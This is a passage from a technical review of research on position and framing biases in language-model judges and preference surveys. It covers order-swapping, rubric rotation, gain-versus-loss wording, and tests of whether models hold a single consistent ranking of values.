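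Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option in one pass instead of writing text. All eight had a position bias, and the largest effect was 24 points. Several are fine-tuned versions of ordinary language models. Perplexity Decider and Clef, for instance, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which had no position bias as an ordinary judge.

| Study | Judges | Form of the reply | Effect of order |
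|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 13 models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat | verdict of better, worse or equal | 7–28% of easier pairs and 25–57% of harder pairs inconsistent, randomness included |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | one letter | pulls of about 1.1, 4.7 and 0.2 towards the second slot, in log-odds |
| Gondara and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron 3 Nano | short verdict, reasoning off | pulls of −0.33, −0.33 and +0.89 on a scale from −2 to +2 |
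| Lukassen and colleagues | five judges of 2026 | short explanation, then verdict | at most 6 points beyond randomness |
| Lukassen and colleagues | eight typed decision models | probabilities only | up to 24 points beyond randomness |

The studies have almost no judges in common, so they don't contradict each other directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 was strongly biased and Claude Haiku 5.5 was not, but the two also replied in different ways. Several judges that replied with only a verdict did badly, while the five newer judges in the October study wrote a short explanation first, so a missing explanation may be one cause. Lukassen and colleagues caution that, for the decision models, their design cannot separate the effect of a missing explanation from that of the fine-tuning or the form of the request. Writing an explanation doesn't always prevent position effects, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o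 also wrote one and had large effects. The judges that Xu and colleagues tested wrote feedback before choosing a score and were still biased towards certain positions in the list.

A panel of different judges does not replace swapping the order of the options. Gondara and colleagues found position biases in opposite directions, which might partly cancel, but the three judges Zhang and colleagues tested were all biased in the same direction. Swapping takes one extra call per pair and works in both cases. For the decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging the two orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, so removing the position bias rarely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it.

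### Scores in a list

The order of options might affect even a judge that grades a single answer. Many graders use a rubric that lists what each score from 1 to 5 means, so choosing a score is a multiple-choice question. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of this list matters for six open-weight models, two each from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3 families. The models graded chat replies, stories and news summaries at temperature zero.

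Swapping two items does not balance a list of five, so Xu and colleagues used the five rotations of the list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and the five rotations of its reverse. Across these ten orderings, each score appears twice in each place, so a judge that ignored position would choose each place 20% of the time. On the news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each place about 20% of the time.

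They then compared three ways of spending ten calls on each item and averaged the ten scores:

- the ten balanced orderings;
- ten orderings drawn at random;
- the standard ordering, 1 to 5, repeated ten times.

The measure was the correlation between these averages and human ratings of the stories and summaries. Balanced and random orderings did about equally well. Their correlations differed by between −0.008 and +0.015 in all 12 combinations of judge and data set, and the difference was statistically clear in only two. Balanced orderings did clearly better than the repeated standard ordering in eight of the 12 combinations and clearly worse in none. The correlation rose most, by 0.07 to 0.08, for judges with a marked position bias, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B. It rose by only about 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B. About 70% of the gain came from the first three orderings and 87% from the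 first five.

Random orderings work nearly as well as exactly balanced ones over many items. A fixed order gives the same scores the same advantage on every item. With $K$ random orders, a score's leftover advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ and changes direction from item to item, so over hundreds of items it acts like a little extra noise. Exact balance matters more for a single decision between two answers. If a system draws ten random orders of a pair, the better answer comes first three times or fewer in 17% of cases, which in the first worked example is few enough to tip the expected vote towards the worse answer. Alternating the two orders avoids this without extra model calls.

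Some of the gain over repeating one ordering may have nothing to do with position. At temperature zero, ten calls with the same prompt return nearly the same score, and Xu and colleagues found that repeating the prompt gave only 8% of the gain from balancing the orderings. Ten different orderings return a mix of scores whose average can fall between whole numbers, which helps match human ratings even if the judge has no position bias. Raising the temperature can have the same effect. It increased Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings of stories from 0.22 to 0.31 without reducing its position bias, while balanced orderings gave that judge no gain on the stories.

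Changing the instructions did not remove the bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the average strength of the bias at 99% of its original level, and asking it to check the options step by step left it at 92%. Describing the scores in running prose instead of a list raised it to 121%. The best of the six prompts gave the judge two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, and reduced the bias to 66%. Changing the temperature had no effect, and more reasoning effort did not reliably reduce the bias.

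Rubric order also affected which answer ranked first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, once with the balanced orderings and once with the repeated standard ordering. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even with the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B, it changed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes probably don't reflect position bias, because a single ordering at temperature zero gives mostly whole-number scores, which often tie. Gondara and colleagues found that a five-point scale left the top score tied in 60% to 66% of prompts. When two candidates tie, any small difference in their averages over ten orderings decides between them. The changes still matter to a system that keeps only the top candidate, but they do not show that the standard ordering chose a worse one.

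A judge that scores several criteria in one reply can also be biased by their order. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and found a detectable effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. For Qwen3.5-9B, moving one criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Here too, reordering clearly improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 combinations, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

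### Multiple-choice questions

The usual exam format has the same bias, and testing every order soon becomes impractical, since twelve options have about 479 million orders. Rotating the list requires far fewer, but it barely changes which option follows which. Option 3 directly follows option 2 in four of the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5, so if a weak option makes the next one look better, that advantage mostly remains. Reversing the list, as in the ten orderings of Xu and colleagues, does change which option follows which, and so does random shuffling.

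Voting over several option orders can make answers more stable without making them much more accurate. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a small decision model with 421 million parameters, on 951 questions. They used every rotation for questions with three or five options, and six random orders for questions with twelve. Laya's answer changed under at least one reordering on 25.8% of the questions, and its accuracy differed by about 10 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last. A confidence-weighted vote over the orderings was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 69.1% for a single order, and took about four times as much computation. Another language model wrote the questions and the answer key, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model.

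The changes were concentrated on questions where Laya had low confidence. Among the third of questions on which it was least confident, 54% of answers changed, compared with 8% among the most confident third. Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in decision models across most of their tests. About 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed when an irrelevant feature of the prompt was changed, compared with 3% of verdicts above 0.9. A system could therefore save calls by reordering the options only when its first answer has low confidence. This would fail with a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, which favours the second option so strongly that it would be confident in the wrong answer whenever that answer came second.

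When the options have a fixed set of places, a model can also be designed to avoid the problem. Khan and L trained Laya with a layout that gives every option the same position numbers and prevents the options from attending to one another as the model reads them. The share of questions whose answer changed when the options were reordered fell to 0.5%, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training on the same data. This method needs no extra calls, but only developers who can train the model can use it.

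A judge with random verdicts needs repeated samples as well as different answer orders. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini about the same pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each, in random order. The majority verdict from 11 votes matched the majority from all 50 with 95% probability on average, but the least stable questions needed 15 votes. If the system splits these votes evenly between the two orders, they account for both the judge's randomness and the effect of answer order.

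### Preferences that travel with the answer

Reordering removes the effects of an answer's position but not those of the answer itself. Suppose the worse of two answers is longer and the judge's bias toward length adds 0.6 in its favor. The better answer's advantage of 0.4 then becomes a disadvantage of 0.2 in both orders. Half the difference between the margins in the two orders is −0.2, so swapping the answers still gives the wrong verdict. Declaring a tie when the orders disagree doesn't help either, because if the position effect is smaller than 0.2, the majority picks the worse answer in both orders.

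The features that judges favor have changed. Lukassen and colleagues used a language model to pad answers with extra words, and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padding while all five judges from 2026 penalized it. When the better answer was padded, the newer judges often switched to the worse one, although the prompt told them to ignore length. Penalizing padding is arguably correct, and the padded versions may also be less clear. Emotional rewriting had a larger effect on the decision models. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and reordering the options would not restore it.

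Adding judges doesn't remove a preference they share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that majority votes and averages can even amplify the resulting errors, and propose estimating the hidden influences from the pattern of scores. Their method separates links between particular judges from a few factors that affect many judges at once, and treats the strongest factor as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. If most judges care more about style than quality, however, the strongest factor is style, so Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of answers with human ratings.

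Human comparisons can also correct a ranking directly, but they are expensive, so Cai and colleagues work out when judges are still useful alongside them. With $n$ human comparisons of $N$ answers, a ranking fitted only to the human data has an expected excess prediction error of about $(N-1)/(2n)$. If the ranking is fixed to the one the judges share and only its scale is estimated, the error is about $1/(2n)$ plus a misfit term for real differences between people and judges. For 21 answers, these errors are $10/n$ and $0.5/n$ plus the misfit. The judges' ranking is therefore better with 100 human comparisons if the misfit is below 0.095, but with 1,000 comparisons the limit falls to 0.0095. Collecting more human comparisons doesn't reduce the misfit or any shared taste that causes it.

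## Experiments that reverse the framing

Reversing the framing, unlike swapping the order of two options, changes how the options are described, and the designer can usually predict which way this will shift the answer. For example, people gamble more often when a choice mentions lives lost than when it mentions lives saved. A neutral paraphrase can shift an answer either way. If two opposed frames shift the answer by equal amounts, pooling them cancels the shifts, just as swapping the order cancels a constant position bias.

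### One voting game in two wordings

In the voting game that Wang and Zhang gave to 82 models, option A is always safe and option B is safe only if enough people pick it. The personal wording describes what happens to the person choosing, while the group wording describes what happens to everyone. The table shows which outcomes each wording states and which it only implies.

| Share picking B | Personal wording | Group wording |
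|---|---|---|
| More than half | A survives (stated), B survives (implied) | everyone survives (stated) |
| Exactly half | A survives (stated), B survives (implied) | not covered |
| Less than half | A survives (stated), B dies (stated) | A survives (implied), B dies (stated) |

Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent and count an exact tie as a win for B in both. The outcomes match except in a tie. A reader of the personal wording learns directly that A is safe but has to infer that B can be safe too.

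A change of answer between the two wordings is not necessarily a mistake. Everyone survives if all pick A or all pick B. Someone who cares only about their own survival should pick A under either wording, but someone who cares about the others has a reason to pick B if enough of them are likely to do so. If the others read the same prompt, its wording is evidence of what they will pick.

Each model received each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.1, with instructions to reply with only a letter. The personal wording produced 1,472 answers of A, 70 of B and 98 refusals or other unusable replies. The group wording produced 346 answers of A, 1,128 of B and 166 unusable replies. B therefore made up 4.3% of replies to the personal wording and 68.8% of replies to the group wording, as reported earlier. Excluding unusable replies, the shares are 4.5% and 76.5%.

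DeepSeek's models moved least, from 25% to 35%. The 14 Claude models reversed as completely as Mistral's. All 210 of their usable replies to the personal wording were A, and all 200 to the group wording were B. Here too, repeating either prompt alone would not have revealed the reversal.

The gap was smaller among replies where the model reasoned before answering. With thinking turned on, B's share was 0.3% under the personal wording and 25.4% under the group wording, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% among the other replies. The two sets of replies come from different models, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

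### What a pooled answer would mean

With equal numbers of the two prompts, the average share for B is about 37%, which doesn't match the models' behavior under either prompt. The winner of a vote depends on the mix of prompts. Across all 82 models, A would win by 1,818 answers to 1,198 with equal numbers, but B would lead by 47% to 44% with two group prompts for every personal one. As with other frames, no theory determines the correct weights.

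Weighting the two wordings equally doesn't give a reliable answer either when their majorities are opposite and nearly equal, because a few unusable replies can then decide the result. Pooled over both wordings, the Mistral models would pick B by 60 votes to 59, only because one reply to the personal wording was unusable. The Claude models would pick A by 210 to 200, because they gave ten more unusable replies to the group wording.

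The same problem arises with gains and losses. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* tested each model on four scenarios, each in both wordings. When given no extra facts, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, which averages 69%. Llama 4 Maverick chose it 84% and 5% of the time, which averages less than half. Most of the difference between these averages comes from the models' answers under loss wording. The average would equal a model's preference without framing only if the two wordings shifted its answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the answers don't show that they do.

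Sometimes a framing effect even runs in the opposite direction from the one expected. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities, with both frames and both answer orders. In one scenario, loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points on average. In an edited version, loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. The 34-point shift would barely have affected a vote, because Jev still chose the certain option in 485 of 500 replies under the loss frame. Averaging probabilities can detect a framing effect that counting choices would miss.

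### When the model may answer "uncertain"

In the voting game, a model that is unsure must still answer A or B. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let seven models answer yes, no or uncertain. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, used four levels for the chance of success, and described each level as a gain ("80% chance of success") or a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding").

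The advice changed category in 32.4% of the pairs, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain frame to "no" under the loss frame. A system that pools these two answers advises against the action if it counts "uncertain" as an abstention, but has a tie if it counts "uncertain" as a vote. How a system treats "uncertain" therefore matters more here than how it settles direct contradictions.

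Reasoning models' insensitivity to gain-loss wording does not fully carry over to advice. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found this insensitivity in choices between gambles with stated payoffs. But one of their reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its advice category in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs. One likely reason is that a model can calculate which gamble pays more on average, while whether to take a medical treatment also depends on what the person values.

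### Questions with a right answer

Asking a model opposite questions can reveal an error even without an answer key. If the model answers "yes" to both "Is this a consumer issue?" and "This is not a consumer issue, correct?", at least one answer is wrong. With an answer key, we can also tell which one.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to test models on 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain but doesn't know whom to name. The correct category is "courts", and each question names either that category or a wrong one, such as "consumer". Each yes-or-no question comes in a plain form and a negated form, so a model that always agrees is right only half the time.

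The nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered 52% to 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. No model answered every version of even one case correctly, although this is a harsh standard because each case had more than 54 versions.

Kim and colleagues scored the answers separately, but a system can combine a plain question with its negation by reversing the answer to the negated one and averaging the two answers. A constant bias towards "yes" then cancels, just as a constant bias towards the first option cancels when answers are averaged across option orderings.

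Averaging answers over opposite framings may leave little information. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put answers to "They should" and "They should not" proposals about 14 moral dilemmas on one scale. Four small open-weight models endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not", so they rejected about three-quarters of the proposals in either form. The average of about 50% mostly reflects this tendency to reject. The scale also counts rejecting "they should not" as endorsement, though it may mean only that the action is allowed. Human coding of a sample showed that the scale overstated real endorsement by 38%.

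On multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that leading questions had the largest effect on smaller models. Mistral 7B was right 88% of the time when the question named the correct option and 27.5% when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%. If a system asked Mistral 7B one leading question for each of the four options, the correct option would get about 43% of the votes on average and each wrong one about 19%. These averages suggest voting could often recover the correct answer, but it would fail in the particular cases where the errors were concentrated. A single neutral question was already right 55% to 62% of the time across the models.

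Even a neutral question can be biased. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested whether six models could compare two people's totals, such as hours spent on home repairs, in 300 scenarios. The correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal". Each scenario had 14 prompts that varied the cue word, how the prompt introduced it and whether it came at the beginning or the end.

With no cue word at the start of the prompt, the models wrongly answered "more" in 26% to 93% of the cases where another answer was correct. Errors generally shifted towards the cue word, and the cue "equal" raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers to as high as 94%. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" 58% of the time when a sentence at the end suggested "less", and only 25% of the time when it suggested "more". Pooling answers from the two framings would not cancel an effect that runs opposite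 to the cue.

Step-by-step reasoning brought most error rates below 30%. When the models also had to give their answer in a fixed format, some of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong label after correct arithmetic. A model might correctly work out that the second person spent more, then report that the first person spent less and choose "less".

### DeFrame: using the opposite frame to revise an answer

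A system can also show the model the opposed question and ask it to reconsider. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, developed such a method for questions that might invite social stereotypes. It takes four model calls:

1. The model answers the user's question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, replacing the evaluative phrase with its antonym and leaving everything else unchanged. "Who was acting calm and reasonably?" becomes a question about who was acting irrationally.
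3. It reads both questions and writes a short guideline for answering them consistently and without stereotypes.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

Lim and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, DeFrame reduced the average bias score by 93% and the gap in bias between positively and negatively framed questions by 92%. On a set of harmful prompts, the gap shrank for all eight models. On yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve an insurance claim, the gap in how the models treated women and men shrank for five models and grew for three.

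The BBQ result needs some caution because Lim and colleagues used only questions whose scenarios lack the information needed to answer them. The correct answer is therefore always "unknown", and DeFrame's instructions tell the model to include this fallback in the guideline. Much of the gain also came without the opposite question. On questions about disability, Llama 3.1 8B's bias score was 7.0 initially, 1.5 after simply revising its answer, 0.5 with a guideline based on the original question alone and 0.2 with the full method. Adding the opposite question did more to reduce the gap between framings, which fell from 3.4 to 0.2. On questions about gender, however, the gap fell only from 2.8 to 2.5.

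Some of the opposed pairs in the tests stated different facts, so a model that answers the two versions differently is responding to that difference rather than to the framing. In one decision about a security clearance, the positive version mentioned the applicant's "good character references" and the negative version mentioned "poor character references".

### Revising compared with voting

A vote can return only an answer that at least one prompt produced. Suppose a model picks the man when asked who was calm and the woman when asked who was irrational. Both answers imply that the woman was irrational, so a vote over both framings returns the stereotyped answer. A revision can replace that answer with "unknown", which neither prompt produced.

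A vote over both framings of a question can treat users more equally than DeFrame, provided that the system builds the same pair of prompts whichever version a user asks. DeFrame starts from the user's own wording and shows the model only that wording in the final step, so two users who ask opposite versions can still get different answers. Lim and colleagues compared DeFrame with other prompting methods but not with a vote over the two framings, so it is unclear which is more accurate for the same number of model calls.

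It may be simpler to put both frames in one prompt. In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues stated the chance of success and the chance of failure together. The share of advice that changed with the framing fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% disagreement between repeated answers to one prompt. Telling the model to rely on the underlying probabilities reduced the share only to 22.8%. For the voting game, the equivalent would be a prompt that states every outcome in the table above, including the tie.

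### From test items to real users

These experiments show that framing can have a large effect on items that researchers built to reveal it. They do not measure how often a real user's phrasing reverses a choice, which also depends on how often people write in a strongly one-sided way and how close the model is to switching its answer. Zhang and colleagues found about as large an effect with conversational paraphrases as with stiff templates, but they wrote the paraphrases themselves. Kim and colleagues took their financial cases from real posts on a help forum, but used a language model to draft the leading questions.

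Models may also recognize a famous experiment and reproduce its result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time under both framings, so the framing effect was near zero. When the prompt named the effect, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording.

A more direct test would be to take a sample of real requests, write the opposite framing of each, and ask the model both versions several times. Counting the requests whose usual answer changes, beyond the number expected from repeating one version, would show how often framing matters in practice.

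## Preference surveys that balance order and wording

Researchers who survey a model's preferences can swap the options and reword the question, but they have no answer key to check the pooled answers against. They can only look at what remains of the answers after balancing, which in one early survey was almost nothing.

### Census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They read off the probability that each model gave to each answer letter instead of sampling answers. With the options in the official order, each model's answers depended little on the question. For example, a given model spread its answers about as widely on whether the respondent gave birth in the past year,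 where most Americans answer "no", as on the respondent's sex, where Americans split almost evenly. All the models had a marked bias towards the letter A, which was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over the possible orders of the options, using up to 5,000 orders for the longest lists and up to 50 for OpenAI's models. After this averaging, base models of all sizes, which are trained only to predict text, gave every option nearly the same probability on every question. Most of the apparent differences between these models had come from how strongly each favored a position or a letter.

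Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, made the models' answers vary from question to question but generally didn't move them closer to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the American population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Tuning clearly moved answers towards the census only in models with more than about 70 billion parameters.

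This result also changes how to read earlier surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. As a check, the researchers shuffled the options of each question once, used the same shuffled order for every model, and found the same overall pattern of which groups each model resembled. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that a model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, so the pattern could be stable and still reveal little about the models. On those polls, the most evenly divided groups included people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and the base models had seemed to represent these groups best.

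A census asks for facts about the respondent, however, and a model has no income or sex to report, so an even split may be a sensible reply. Later models answer questions about preferences much more definitely. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, by Jonghyun Jee and Aaron Shaw, eight models, most of them recent, chose between pairs of films in random order. They picked films that critics admire over box-office hits in 66% to 88% of the direct matchups, depending on the model. The questions in the two surveys are too different to show whether a 2026 model would still answer the census evenly.

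### Fitting one scale of value

The most influential attempt to recover a model's preferences treats whatever inconsistency remains after balancing as noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt showed two outcomes, labeled A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the reply. The procedure for most experiments was:

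1. Ask about a pair ten times at a temperature of 1, then ten more times with the outcomes swapped.
2. Count how often the model chose each outcome across all 20 replies.
3. Fit a scale of value to these shares.
4. Choose new pairs whose fitted values are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, and repeat.

The fitted scale is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, as if the model drew a slightly different value for the outcome each time it answered. How often it picks $x$ rather than $y$ then depends on the gap between the two averages, relative to how much the values vary:

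$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The normal distribution (the bell curve) converts $z$ into a probability. A $z$ of 0 gives 50%, and a $z$ of 1 gives 84%.

Larger models fitted this scale better and were more decisive, and the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. They then used the scale to calculate trade-offs they had not asked the models about directly. In the best-known example, the scale implied that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

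They also checked whether the values depended on the form of the question. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with close equivalents, and changed the labels from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the questions after long logs of software work. The values that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini assigned to the outcomes correlated strongly across all these versions.

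These checks are useful, but a high correlation is fairly easy to get when the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, because two rankings can agree on nearly all the obvious comparisons and differ on the close ones. The rewordings were also mild. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter who reran the published code changed the questions about saving lives so that each option also stated who would die. The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini between nationalities and religions became much weaker, although they didn't disappear. One of the paper's authors had tried several other phrasings and reported similar results for all of them. The commenter's version removed an ambiguity, since a model could read the original question as asking which piece of news it would rather hear. Balancing over several wordings would not remove this ambiguity if all of them shared it.

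### Does always picking "A" mean indifference?

Critics on social media and in the same forum raised a different objection, showing pairs of options whose order influenced the answer more than their content did. Some readers took this as a sign that the survey was measuring something other than preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that a model forced to choose between two outcomes it values equally may always pick the same letter. Among pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. Averaging over both orders turns either habit into a 50–50 split, the expected result for a model that is indifferent.

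In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The model therefore does respond to the content, and it switches to answering "A" at a sum between those where its preference is clear. Across a wide range of models, fitting the scale to answers averaged over the two orders predicted choices left out of the fit much better than fitting it without averaging.

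Neither piece of evidence distinguishes indifference from a weak preference that the letter overrides. Suppose a model values the car at $4,500 and adds $2,000 to the value of whichever option is labeled A. The $3,000 wins as option A, at $5,000 to $4,500, and the car wins as option A, at $6,500 to $3,000. The model answers "A" both times even though it clearly prefers the car. It also takes the $10,000 and refuses the $1,000 in both orders, as GPT-4o did. Averaging should improve the fit in this case too, because the fitted scale has no term for order and averaging removes most of the order effect.

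### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested the difference in *Fragile Preferences* by asking about each pair in both orders equally often, once at temperature 0 and once at temperature 1. They sorted the results as follows.

| Type of preference | Pooled share for the favored option at temperature zero | Pooled share at a temperature of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | about 100% | above 50% |
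| Fragile | about 50%, because the position decides | above 50% |
| Indifferent | about 50%, because the position decides | 50% |

Randomness can reveal a preference because it sometimes lets the preferred option win even when it is listed second. In one illustration, option $a$ is worth 5, option $b$ is worth 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. Without noise, whichever option comes first wins. If the value of the first option also varies at random by up to 0.4 in either direction, $a$ wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and $b$ wins 87.5% of the time when listed first. Pooled over both orders, $b$ wins 62.5% of the time.

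Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two colors is better for a child's room and which of two résumés is stronger. For each model, they looked for pairs at four levels of quality in which neither option won consistently. Across the three models, this gave 12 pairs of colors. At temperature zero, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair, so the survey above would have recorded indifference on all 12.

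With 600 answers per pair at a temperature of 1, the models had a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 color pairs. The preferred color won 54% to 56% of the time in five of these pairs and 61% to 65% in the other three. The models had a preference in 5 of the 12 résumé pairs, and the strongest was 66% to 34%. For these pairs, the order of the options at temperature zero made the model choose one that was inferior by its own standard. Yin and colleagues don't claim that the losing résumé was worse for an employer.

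The position effect also fits poorly with the idea that models use a fixed position to signal "no preference", because its direction changed with the quality of the options. Models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Claude 4 Sonnet, which the researchers added as a stronger model, picked the first of two well-suited colors 91% of the time and the second of two unsuitable ones, onyx and obsidian, 98% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did lean the same way across the unclear pairs in Mazeika and colleagues' survey, but those prompts asked for a letter, while the color prompts asked for the name of a color. The two surveys may therefore have measured different habits, one tied to the letter and the other to the place in the list.

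The order-swap algebra still works despite the change of direction, as long as the pull is about the same in both orders of a given pair. But because the direction changes, a survey can't estimate one pull from a few pairs and subtract it from the rest.

The indifference argument is a fair approximation for many order-dependent pairs but wrong as a general rule. Treating a 55% preference as 50% makes little difference when a researcher wants a rough scale over 500 outcomes. It matters more when a system has to choose between two close options, or when someone calculates an exchange rate from the values. Twenty answers per pair are also too few to detect weak preferences directly, because the standard error of the share can be as high as 11 percentage points. The fitted scale makes up for some of this by using the model's choices in other pairs. Yin and colleagues deliberately looked for close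 pairs, so their results do not show how common fragile preferences are among ordinary pairs, and they did not repeat the 600-answer test on Claude 4 Sonnet.

When comparing résumés, Claude 3 Haiku preferred some applicants' names to others. It chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the names carried no information about ability. Every résumé therefore had to appear equally often with each name, as well as in each position.

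### Testing for a single ranking

A scale like the one in *Utility Engineering* assumes that one ranking underlies all the answers. Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They used seven open-weight models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, and four tasks with 50 items each. In two tasks, the models had to judge which of two jokes is funnier and, based on the online experiment Moral Machine, which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two tasks had correct answers. The models had to choose which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

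Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and each model was given every pair several times in each order under each of four prompts. The four prompts combined two phrasings of the question with the presence or absence of a role, such as "professional comedian". Random letters replaced A and B as labels.

The test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks the train over the bus 70% of the time and the bus over the car 60% of the time. If each option has a single value and the same kind of random noise affects every option, the gap in value between train and car is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. The train should then beat the car at least 70% of the time. In symbols, whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half,

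$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

If the train beats the car only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points.

Some shortfalls will arise by chance, so the researchers needed to know how large they would be if a single ranking were correct. They did this in four steps:

1. Rank the items by their average share of wins against all the others.
2. Average the shortfall over all sets of three items, counting it as zero where the property holds.
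3. Fit a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win shares into a probability of winning. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls when the gap grows.
4. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers per pair, and count how often the simulated shortfall is as large as the real one.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed shortfall was larger than chance would explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

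Pooling could itself cause the excess shortfall, because prompts that each give a consistent ranking can produce a circular one when pooled, as in the earlier example with trains, buses and cars. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test on each of the eight combinations of prompt and order separately. The excess shortfall remained in every combination that they report. Its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. The smallest of these have no practical importance, but a test with enough answers will detect almost any departure from a model.

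The test is limited because it did not separate out the effect of the random letters used as labels. According to the published procedure, the program draws one pair of letters for each pair of items and keeps it for all the prompts and orders. If a model tends to choose some letters over others, this would shift the results for each pair of items by a different amount and could create shortfalls even within one prompt and one order. The researchers say they could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on prompts and order.

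The test also assumes that the noise is the same for every item, while the Thurstonian model lets it differ. Suppose the average values of the train, the bus and the car are 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the train and the bus and 3 for the car. The model then picks the train over the bus 92% of the time, the bus over the car 63% and the train over the car 74%. The shortfall is 18 points, although there is only one ranking. A large shortfall therefore does not by itself refute the scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. A true cycle would, because under their formula the outcome with the higher average value always wins more than half the time. The example from GPT-OSS 20B is such a cycle.

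### A mixture of rankings

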